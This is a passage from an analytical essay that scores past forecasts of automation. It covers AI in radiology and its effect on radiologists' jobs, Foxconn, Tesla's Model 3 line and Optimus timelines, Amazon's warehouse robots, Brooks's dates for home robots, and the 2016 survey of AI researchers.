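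The evidence that AI can read mammograms without a doctor is weaker than the certificate might suggest. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that Vara's main study, of 463,094 women in Germany, tested software that helped radiologists. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used it and 5.7 when they didn't, but they chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed. The Spanish trial is more relevant, but it tested a competitor's product.

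Vara says screening programmes won't adopt unattended mammogram reading as soon as it is certified, and some national guidelines forbid it. It will count as deployed when a programme starts sending women results that no radiologist has checked.

Companies are meanwhile trying to automate report writing rather than replace radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers a tool from Aidoc that writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software in late November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product.

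### Jobs, pay and training

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of radiologists working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 job postings were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rose by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to about 400. The clinic may have hired the additional radiologists from other hospitals, though, so the national figure is more informative.

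Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives $520,000 for 2025, which she says was over 48% more than in 2015. The two figures are consistent if hers comes from the previous year's survey. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same decade, so radiologists' real pay rose by about a tenth. Translators' pay fell while their numbers were still growing, which suggests that software had begun to compete with them in a way it hasn't with radiologists.

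Some of the evidence that people quote about shortages is about imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, and not radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), for example, describes a shortage of 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hinton made no forecast about technologists.

Hinton's second claim therefore has a stretch factor of at least 2 on the five-year deadline and at least 1 on the ten-year one. These minimums understate how wrong he was, because employment and pay have both moved in the opposite direction.

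His advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened the American shortage if medical schools had followed it. An American radiologist trains for five or six years after medical school, so someone who began in 2017 qualified in about 2022 or 2023, when radiologists were scarce. The country has roughly 1,000 training places a year, so stopping in 2017 would have added about 5,000 to its existing vacancies by now.

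Some students took the warning seriously. Wachter reports that in 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology training places, because many thought the career too risky. By 2024 nearly twice as many American medical students were choosing diagnostic radiology, and in 2025 the programmes offered a record 1,208 places. Hinton's remark was probably the best-known argument against the career, though it was hardly the only influence on these choices.

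A student who starts today faces a different decision, because a career in radiology may last until the 2060s. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that training should change rather than stop, because people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. This is a good reason to train some radiologists, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

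### Why better reading didn't mean fewer radiologists

A device that detects only one condition saves a radiologist very little time. Wachter describes a demonstration of software that found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another an inch away, in a bone it hadn't been trained on. A patient with unexplained weight loss might have any of hundreds of conditions. Even if software rules out one of them perfectly, a radiologist still has to check the scan for the rest.

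American regulation has reinforced this. Companies have generally needed separate approval for each condition, and Wachter says each approval can cost over $1 million. At that price, covering RADAR's 146 conditions would cost more than $146 million before the first sale. Mousa adds that a company must get new approval when it retrains an approved model.

Narrow coverage probably explains much of what happened in the past decade but will explain less of the next one. Blake reports that an FDA-cleared device now checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that in September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that finds several kinds of abnormality and is based on a single large model.

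Radiologists also use information that isn't in the scan. Wachter recalls that in the early 1980s, a faint smudge on a chest X-ray could be normal or a sign of AIDS-related pneumonia, depending on who the patient was. Radiologists compare new scans with old ones too, sometimes today's CT with an MRI from two years ago. Language models can now read medical records, so this obstacle to automation may not last either.

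Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Mousa. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach, and some carry out procedures. If software did all the diagnosis and the other work stayed the same, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with two-thirds as many radiologists.

But the number of scans hasn't stayed the same. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI helped make imaging faster and cheaper. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose software saves 44% of reading time, as in MASAI, and reading is a third of the job. Each scan then needs about 15% less of a radiologist's time, and the number of radiologists needed becomes

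1.25 × 0.85 ≈ 1.07

times what it was, an increase of 7%. The actual saving in the United States has surely been smaller, because MASAI saved time largely by dropping the second reader, and American hospitals mostly use only one. If software did all the reading, the same sum would be 1.25 × 0.67 ≈ 0.83, a fall of 17%. So growth in scanning can hide a partial saving, but on these figures it would not have been enough to offset complete automation of reading.

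Payment and liability help explain why reading scans has not been fully automated, even where the software is good. If Medicare pays only when a physician reads the scan, software that reads it first adds to the hospital's costs unless it makes the physician faster. It is also unclear who is responsible when software misses a cancer. A fault in a widely used program could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, many more than a careless radiologist would, and Mousa says insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis for that reason. A better model could overcome the software's limits but would not by itself change these rules.

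### Do doctors and AI work better together?

In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologist to catch some of the 5% that the software misses. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 0.5% of nodules (5% of 10%). But faint nodules are hard for both to find, so the actual share would be higher. Accepting every nodule that either one reports also means accepting both sets of false alarms.

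The experiments mostly show that AI helps doctors find things, though few of them also tested the AI alone.

| Task and measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in MASAI: share of cancers caught | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |
| Reading mammograms in an experiment: AUC | 0.87 | 0.89 | No figure for this comparison |
| Colonoscopy: share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |
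| Diagnosing written cases: score | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The mammogram experiment comes from *ESR Essentials*, and the rest are trials that Sánchez reviews. RADAR also helped radiologists, raising the share of abnormalities they found by 10% and cutting their average reading time by 30.7%.

The written cases, which doctors worked on with or without GPT-4, are the only ones in the table that compare the machine alone with a doctor using it, and the machine alone did much better. Doctors evidently had a better diagnosis available and often didn't use it. The trial used short written descriptions rather than images or real patients, so it doesn't show that a radiologist makes image-reading software worse. But it undermines the assumption that a person and a machine together must do better than the machine alone.

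A radiologist working with AI plausibly helps most by dismissing false alarms. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimates that AI reading alone would miss 85 cancers instead of 144, but would produce 4,097 false positives, many more than with a radiologist involved. These figures come from a simulation and depend on the accuracy that the researchers assumed.

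Doctors do not always recognize when software is wrong. Wachter says that when the mammogram programs of the 1990s marked a harmless area, doctors afraid of missing a cancer often recommended biopsies they wouldn't otherwise have ordered. Sánchez reports that mammogram readers in later experiments became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, physicians who had been taught about AI were still misled by its mistakes. Nina Kottler, a radiologist at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests checking for this by comparing how often radiologists accept a system's results with how often the system is right. If they accept 99% of the results from a system that is right 95% of the time, they are accepting some of its mistakes.

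Working with AI may also weaken doctors' skills. After some Polish doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4%. Sánchez treats this as a warning rather than proof, because the study compared two periods and something else may have changed between them. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, has a similar worry about young radiologists, whose reports are close to a senior doctor's level with the software but fall back to a beginner's level without it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan first and then compare their answer with RADAR's. This would protect their skills but give up much of the time the software could save.

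### Wrong on timing, or wrong?

In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his new forecast that AI and radiologists together will do most medical image interpretation, which he expects to make radiologists much more efficient as well as more accurate.

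The narrower reading makes his first claim look fairly good, but that reading doesn't fit everything he said in 2016. His call to stop training radiologists makes sense only if hospitals will need fewer of them, and Wachter quotes him as adding that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". His new forecast is more plausible than the old one, but it would be hard to disprove, because he attached no date to it and AI already plays some part in a lot of image reading.

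Wachter also thinks Hinton may have been right about the eventual outcome. He suspects that radiology will eventually need fewer people, or the same number to read far more scans, but that job losses will take several decades. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at Wachter's university, also expects plenty of work for human radiologists for the next several decades. If displacement came in 2046, Hinton's stretch factor would be 6 for his five-year deadline and 3 for his ten-year one.

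Gans is more optimistic. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one shows that the air is safe, so he thinks radiologists' success should make people in other jobs less worried about AI. The comparison works only if radiologists have already been exposed to the kind of AI that those people fear. For most of the decade, radiologists worked with software that checked for one condition at a time, and a doctor still had to read every scan. Their jobs have survived partial automation of one part of their work, but software that can read almost any scan, and is allowed to do so without a doctor, would be a much harder test.

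## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Machines still can't do all human work, so the stretch factor is already more than 3, measured from either date.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the passage around Simon's famous sentence, in which he also expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage over them. These included some face-to-face services and work that needs "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings. This forecast about jobs has held up much better than his forecast about capability, which failed. Software now reads mammograms and translates contracts, while people still clean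 hotel rooms and fit the wiring in cars.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. That reading seems too generous, since Simon's phrase "any work" excludes little. But Simon's guess about which work people would keep was unusually good for 1960.

### A million robots at Foxconn

In July 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, told workers that the company would go from 10,000 robots to a million within three years. Factories worldwide had about 1.15 million industrial robots at the time. Foxconn had about 40,000 in 2016 and 100,000 in 2019. All Chinese factories together had about two million in 2024, so Foxconn would have needed to own half of them to reach a million by then. It has almost certainly still not reached that number, which makes the stretch factor at least 5.

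Robots are good at polishing a metal case, because the case is rigid and always in the same place. Assembling a phone is harder for them. It involves tiny screws, glue and thin cables that bend, and a worker can feel when a screw has gone in crooked. Apple, Foxconn's biggest customer, also changes its phones every year, so a machine designed for one model has little time to earn back its cost.

Even so, robots may have replaced many people. In 2016 a local official said that Foxconn's factory in Kunshan had cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000 by introducing robots. Some of those jobs may have gone because orders moved elsewhere. But if robots caused even half of the cut, large job losses began when Foxconn had about 4% of the robots Gou had promised.

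### People return to the Model 3 line

By 2017 robots did most of the welding and painting in car factories, but people still did nearly all of the final assembly. Elon Musk wanted to automate that as well. In 2016 he described a future Tesla production line with essentially no people on it, because people would slow it down. According to Fortune (2026), he also aimed to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, an effort he called "production hell".

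Tesla built only 2,425 Model 3s in the last three months of 2017. It first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, a stretch factor of about 2 if the forecast dates from July 2017. Tesla reached that rate partly by removing automation. It tore out a complicated network of conveyor belts and put up another assembly line in a tent, where people did most of the work. One robot laid fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs but often failed to pick them up. Tesla tested the cars without the mats, found no difference, and removed the mats and the robot. In April 2018 Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" and that excessive automation had been his mistake.

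Long automated lines break down often even when each machine is fairly reliable. Suppose a line has 100 stations that each work 99% of the time, and the whole line stops when any of them fails. If the failures are independent, the line runs 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. Factories can reduce the problem by keeping spare parts and half-finished cars between stations. They can also staff the least reliable stations with people, who can notice and straighten a bent clip.

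Musk therefore met his production target about six months late, but his production line without people still doesn't exist. Factories have kept buying robots for the jobs that suit robots. They installed 542,000 in 2024, and the world total reached about 4.7 million, four times the 2011 total.

### Picking in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon initially avoided the problem of getting robots to grasp objects. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots carry whole shelves to a person, who picks out the right item. By mid-2025 Amazon had more than a million robots, but most of them move goods rather than pick them up.

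In May 2019 Scott Anderson, a director of Amazon's robotics operation, said that a fully automated warehouse was at least ten years away. The next month Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that robotic grasping would be solved within ten years. Anderson gave an earliest date for full automation, while Bezos gave a latest date for grasping. Both could be right, because a warehouse might keep people for other tasks after robots can pick items.

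| Year | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Winner of Amazon's picking contest, from Delft in the Netherlands | About 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person; about one pick in six failed |
| 2022 | Sparrow, an arm with suction cups | Could handle about 65% of the kinds of product in stock |
| 2025 | Vulcan, an arm with touch sensors | Could handle about 75% of the kinds of product in stock, at about human speed |

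These robots did different jobs, so the table doesn't show a steady trend, but the improvement in speed is large and isn't limited to demonstrations. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that their system had put items onto crowded shelves more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse. But a robot that handles three-quarters of the products leaves people to do the rest, which are more awkward to handle. Bezos's forecast has two and a half years left to run.

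Much of the progress has come from making the task easier. Brooks points out that suction cups have become much better at picking from jumbled piles, while robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly. A suction cup changes shape to fit whatever it touches, so the robot needs less control over the contact. Companies also choose plastic bags that suction won't tear open.

Amazon's workforce grew enormously as it added robots, but the number of employees per site has begun to fall. The average site had about 670 employees in 2024, the fewest in 16 years. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents about avoiding more than 600,000 American hires by 2033. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. If the plan works, the first effect will be jobs that are never created rather than mass dismissals, similar to what economists found for American translators.

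### Why hands are harder than chess

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been refining the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us and we underestimate their difficulty. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so we aren't very good at it and find it hard.

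The evolutionary explanation is plausible but incomplete. Sight is also ancient, yet neural networks became very good at recognising objects once they could train on millions of labelled photographs. Nobody had a comparable record of what hands do and feel. The paradox therefore fits manipulation better than perception today, and a lack of data may explain the difficulty of manipulation as well as evolution does.

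The physics of a simple grip shows what a robot needs to know. Suppose two fingers hold a glass from opposite sides. Let W be its weight, μ the coefficient of friction between finger and glass, and N the force with which each finger presses. The glass stays up only if

N ≥ W ÷ 2μ

A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. To hold it between two fingers, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger must press with at least 7.5 newtons. A camera can't measure the coefficient directly, and a robot that always presses hard will crush a paper cup. A person feels the glass start to slip and tightens their grip within about a tenth of a second.

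Small position errors that would be harmless in the air also matter much more once a robot touches something. If its fingers and the object have a combined stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, closing the fingers 2 millimetres too far adds 20 newtons of force. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, argues that the job in robotics is to decide which forces to apply and when, though newcomers think it is to specify motions.

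An experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson shows how much people depend on touch. A volunteer took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see and move normally. Most robots have much less sense of touch than a healthy hand, so they work with a similar handicap.

### Brooks's dates for home robots

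Some forecasts of household robots were too vague to be proven wrong. In 1978 John McCarthy, another founder of AI, said domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", according to Muehlhauser. Rodney Brooks, whose dates for driverless taxis mostly held up, made more precise forecasts about robots in January 2018.

| Brooks's prediction | Date | Position in 2026, according to Brooks |
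|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030; by 2040 ("I hope!") | Very slow progress |
| A laboratory robot can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | No earlier than 2026 | No demonstration |
| People can buy such a robot | No earlier than 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one | In doubt |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing | No earlier than 2028 | No robot reliably does even one |
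| A robot carries parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory no earlier than 2025; in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

In mid-2026 Brooks marked both 2028 dates as correct, 18 months early. They look likely to hold, but all of these forecasts except the 2040 date for hands are one-sided. He says he was too optimistic, because he had expected the ageing of rich countries to increase funding for care research.

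His forecast requires a home robot to handle steps, and robots would have met it early without that requirement. He acknowledges that Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner made by Matic already find their way around homes impressively, but neither can climb a step. The forecast is stricter than many customers would be, since a robot that can't go upstairs could still be useful to someone in a flat. But he seems right to reject demonstrations in tidy imitation homes with wide walkways. He knows how messy real homes are, because iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into them.

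Caring for the elderly is harder still. A robot that helps someone out of bed must be strong enough to support an adult and gentle enough not to bruise them. A robot that strong tends to be heavy, which makes it dangerous if it falls. Many companies now build lighter humanoids, but Brooks notes that these can't hold up a person.

### Optimus from 2021 to 2027

Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021. He had no working prototype, so a person in a tight costume danced on stage. According to Fortune (2022), he thought the robot could go on sale as early as 2023.

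| Musk's statement | Target | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | On sale as early as 2023 | Not on sale |
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024; deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Not met |
| June 2024 | A thousand or more at work in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Not met |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla in 2025; "hopefully" high production for other companies in 2026 | Some built in 2025; no deliveries to other companies |
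| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things | About 1,000 at most; no significant factory work |
| January 2026 | Significant production, probably around the end of 2026 | Early production has begun; Tesla has published no output figure |
| December 2026 | Production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027; deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

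*Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024) gives the 2024 delivery targets. The most damaging evidence about the next year's targets is Musk's own statement to investors in January 2026, quoted in Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026), that Tesla's factories weren't using the robot "in a material way". A year earlier, he had been "confident" that several thousand would be useful by then. He can't blame regulators or customers, because he was forecasting only 11 months ahead and about his own company's factories.

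Reports differ on how many robots Tesla built. Verdict cites a report that it built hundreds, while Fast Company Middle East cites two people in the supply chain who said it built close to 1,000 before manufacturing stopped. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of the January 2025 target.

Musk gave the latest dates at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3 (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*). He expected Optimus to reach homes in about a year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. In a little over five years, the date for the first sales has slipped by four years, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2027. This is slightly better than his record on driving, where the date has slipped by a full year every year. If the Optimus date kept slipping at the same rate, the first sales would come in about 2031. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on only two dates, but it is a better guide than the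 latest date alone.

Tesla has started making its Optimus robot on a production line. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) describes a line in Fremont, California, that should eventually produce a million robots a year. Musk expects reaching that rate to take at least a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla's third-quarter report did not list any orders or revenue for the robot.

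The hand remains the hardest part of the hardware. Its fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin, they don't heal. Musk also said the AI was unfinished, and he wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month.

Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but its Optimus robots have no customers yet. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. 10,000 robots practising for 20 hours a day would produce 200,000 hours of data daily. That could help a lot, but Tesla would have to build thousands of robots before knowing whether they will be useful, and it may have to redesign their hands afterwards.

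### What humanoids do at work

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. Many went to laboratories, schools and entertainers, so the number doing a worker's job was lower. Factories buy about 40 times as many ordinary industrial robots each year.

Brooks mentions the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Worldwide shipments were 13,000 in 2025, so they would have to nearly quadruple every year to reach that number, even if every robot went to an American home.

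Some humanoids do perform paid work. Digit, made by Agility Robotics, had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. At a BMW factory, robots from the start-up Figure loaded metal parts for welding. They worked a total of more than 1,250 hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), or about seven months of full-time work for one person. Brooks's claim in January 2026 that humanoids had shown no practical work was therefore too strong, although these jobs use rigid objects in a prepared space. For comparison, he says a Sawyer, a one-armed robot without legs from his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory retired it in 2025.

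Speed is another limit. In early 2026 an executive at UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times that its humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. A slow robot that is cheap and works through the night may still pay for itself, but only if nobody has to watch it.

Safety rules make that harder. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. A robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone when its motors stop, so companies often keep people away from it. Wheels would remove much of the problem, and Brooks expects many successful "humanoids" to have them.

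People still do much of the work of home robots by remote control. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it planned to have staff operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter watched a remotely controlled NEO take five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Some videos have hidden this kind of help. Morris describes one from early 2024 in which Optimus seemed to fold laundry but was copying a person just outside the frame.

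One remote worker at Waymo can help dozens of taxis because each car drives itself nearly all the time. An operator who moves a robot's arms can usually control only one robot, so washing a household's dishes this way still takes at least one person's time. Judged by whether they save labor, home humanoids that rely on operators have not reached their deployment date, even if customers have paid for them.

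### Have robot foundation models changed the pace?

Until recently, engineers programmed or trained a robot separately for almost every task. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots, so that it learns to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. The earlier training can help the robot handle a cup that wasn't in the recordings.

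Early evidence suggested that this works. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested its model RT-2 on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. It succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous model, which had learned much less from the internet. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

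When a robot learns only by copying people, a small mistake can put it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next move is likely to be worse. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence addressed this by also training a model on its own attempts and on corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for more than twelve hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

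The results from 2026 are stronger. In April, the start-up Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, after about an hour of robot data for each task. The same month, Physical Intelligence showed a robot using an air fryer, which had barely appeared in its training data, while a person talked it through the steps. These results suggest that teaching robots new tasks has become much cheaper. The cost of programming each task was a major reason Foxconn and Tesla kept people on their lines, so that could matter for automation even if robots' hands improve slowly.

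Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record touch or force, and he expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also objects to demonstrations, partly on statistical grounds. If a robot succeeds 86% of the time, it will get through a series of 20 trials without a failure about once in every 20 series, and a company can choose which series to publish. Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't a neutral judge of humanoids, but his statistical argument doesn't depend on his neutrality.

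A 99% success rate is also less impressive in a factory than in a laboratory. A robot that does one task a minute at that rate fails about every 100 minutes, and someone has to be nearby to fix the problem. At 99.9%, it fails about every 17 hours. Brooks's rule is that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9% at low cost, and ten more for each additional nine (99.99%, then 99.999%).

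The rule is hard to test because it doesn't specify which demonstration to count from. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded 50 out of 50 unfamiliar towels, taking about 25 minutes per towel. If we count from then, the earliest date for cheap and dependable laundry robots was about 2020, which was too optimistic. If we count from the robots that worked in unfamiliar homes in 2025, the earliest date is about 2035, just before Brooks's forecast about hands comes due.

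## Forecasts that proved too slow

People remember the forecasts in the earlier sections largely because they failed. Experts rarely become famous for saying in 2016 that a task would take 30 years if a machine then does it in ten. A collection of well-known forecasts therefore exaggerates how often people expect automation too soon. A fairer test is to find people who predicted when machines would do many different tasks, all at the same time and before anyone knew which predictions would be wrong, and to score every prediction.

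### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The best such list comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers replied, about a fifth of those invited. They estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks and several occupations. Each person saw only a few of the tasks, so between 24 and 52 people gave estimates for each one. The paper combines their answers into a probability curve for each task, and the table gives the year in which the curve reached 50%.

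| Task | Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | 0.9 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold unfamiliar laundry, but apparently not at that speed | At least 1.9 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Done by early 2023 | At most 0.9 |
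| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Done between 2023 and 2025 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Done by early 2023 | At most 0.8 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Apparently not done | At least 1.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Done in about 2023 | 0.7 |
| Drive a truck for a living | 2027 | Driverless freight on a few routes | Not yet due |
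| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Apparently done in 2026 | 0.8 |
| Beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they have | 2034 | Apparently not done | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Done in 2025 | 0.3 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not done | Not yet due |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Proofs in 2026; finding the theorems is less clear | 0.2 for the proofs |

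The researchers' forecasts were roughly right for speech, translation and code, but much too slow for mathematics. The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates in which the typical entrant solves very few problems. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers had expected this to take about 34 years, but it took nine.

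The two overdue tasks in the table both require hands, which fits what happened at Foxconn and Tesla. Running, however, has progressed faster than forecast. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human record. At that pace it would also have won a 5-kilometre race, about two years ahead of the forecast. Running on a clear road requires balance and strong motors, but not the uncertain contact that makes it hard to fold a shirt. The evidence covers only three physical tasks, but it suggests that manipulation, rather than physical tasks in general, has taken longer than forecast.

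Progress on some mental tasks was also slower than forecast. The researchers expected a program to beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds by 2019 and at StarCraft II by 2022. Patrick Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that neither had happened. He found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

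### How the wording decides the score

The 2034 forecast for Go is easy to misquote because Grace and colleagues asked when a computer would win after playing only as many games as a top professional. Without that limit, a computer had already won. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months before the survey. Grace and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games and Lee 50,000, so the forecast is about learning from 2,000 times less experience. AlphaGo's victory therefore doesn't show whether the forecast was too slow.

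Machines probably reached the standard set in the translation forecast before 2025, perhaps even before the forecast date. The survey asked only for the standard of someone fluent in both languages but not trained as a translator. The forecast looks about a year early next to the capability date of 2025 for ordinary documents because that date is for matching professionals.

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human StarCraft players, but this success counted as a failure under the survey's strict conditions. The survey required a program to beat the very best players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen, but AlphaStar read the positions of units from a special interface. DeepMind then moved on to other problems.

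The respondents were asked about feasibility, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Nobody has much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the lack of a winning program is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. The laundry forecast is a better test, because several companies have tried hard to build a robot that folds laundry and would make money if they succeeded.

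The essay had to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant programs that look for copied text. Levermore marked the task as not yet done in February 2023. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4, which got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, a high-school exam that includes essays. If the phrase also covers newer programs that try to recognise AI writing, the date when AI first managed the task is less certain.

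On these judgements, Levermore counted ten tasks as done by February 2023, whereas the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. So the overall pace they forecast was about right for the first six and a half years.

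The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the proportion that Levermore counted as done, would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed hindsight to choose 31%, and Levermore's method rounds the researchers' probabilities down, which may have worsened their score. Still, the score mainly reflects how well they predicted the total number of tasks done. It is also little evidence of how well they forecast progress in mathematics, because they gave those tasks low probabilities for 2023 and the tasks had not been done by then. The large errors on mathematics appeared only in 2025 and 2026.

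### The date for human-level AI

The researchers also forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than AGI, since it includes physical work and cost. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compare these forecasts with those from two later survey rounds. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation.

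| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Wait in years | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2022, the date by which AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task hardly moved, so the predicted wait shrank almost as fast as the years passed, unlike the wait in Musk's forecasts. Over the next year, after ChatGPT appeared, the date moved 13 years earlier, which means the 2022 forecast was too slow by the researchers' own later estimate.

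Forecasts sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which the forecast was 2060. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be due to chance.

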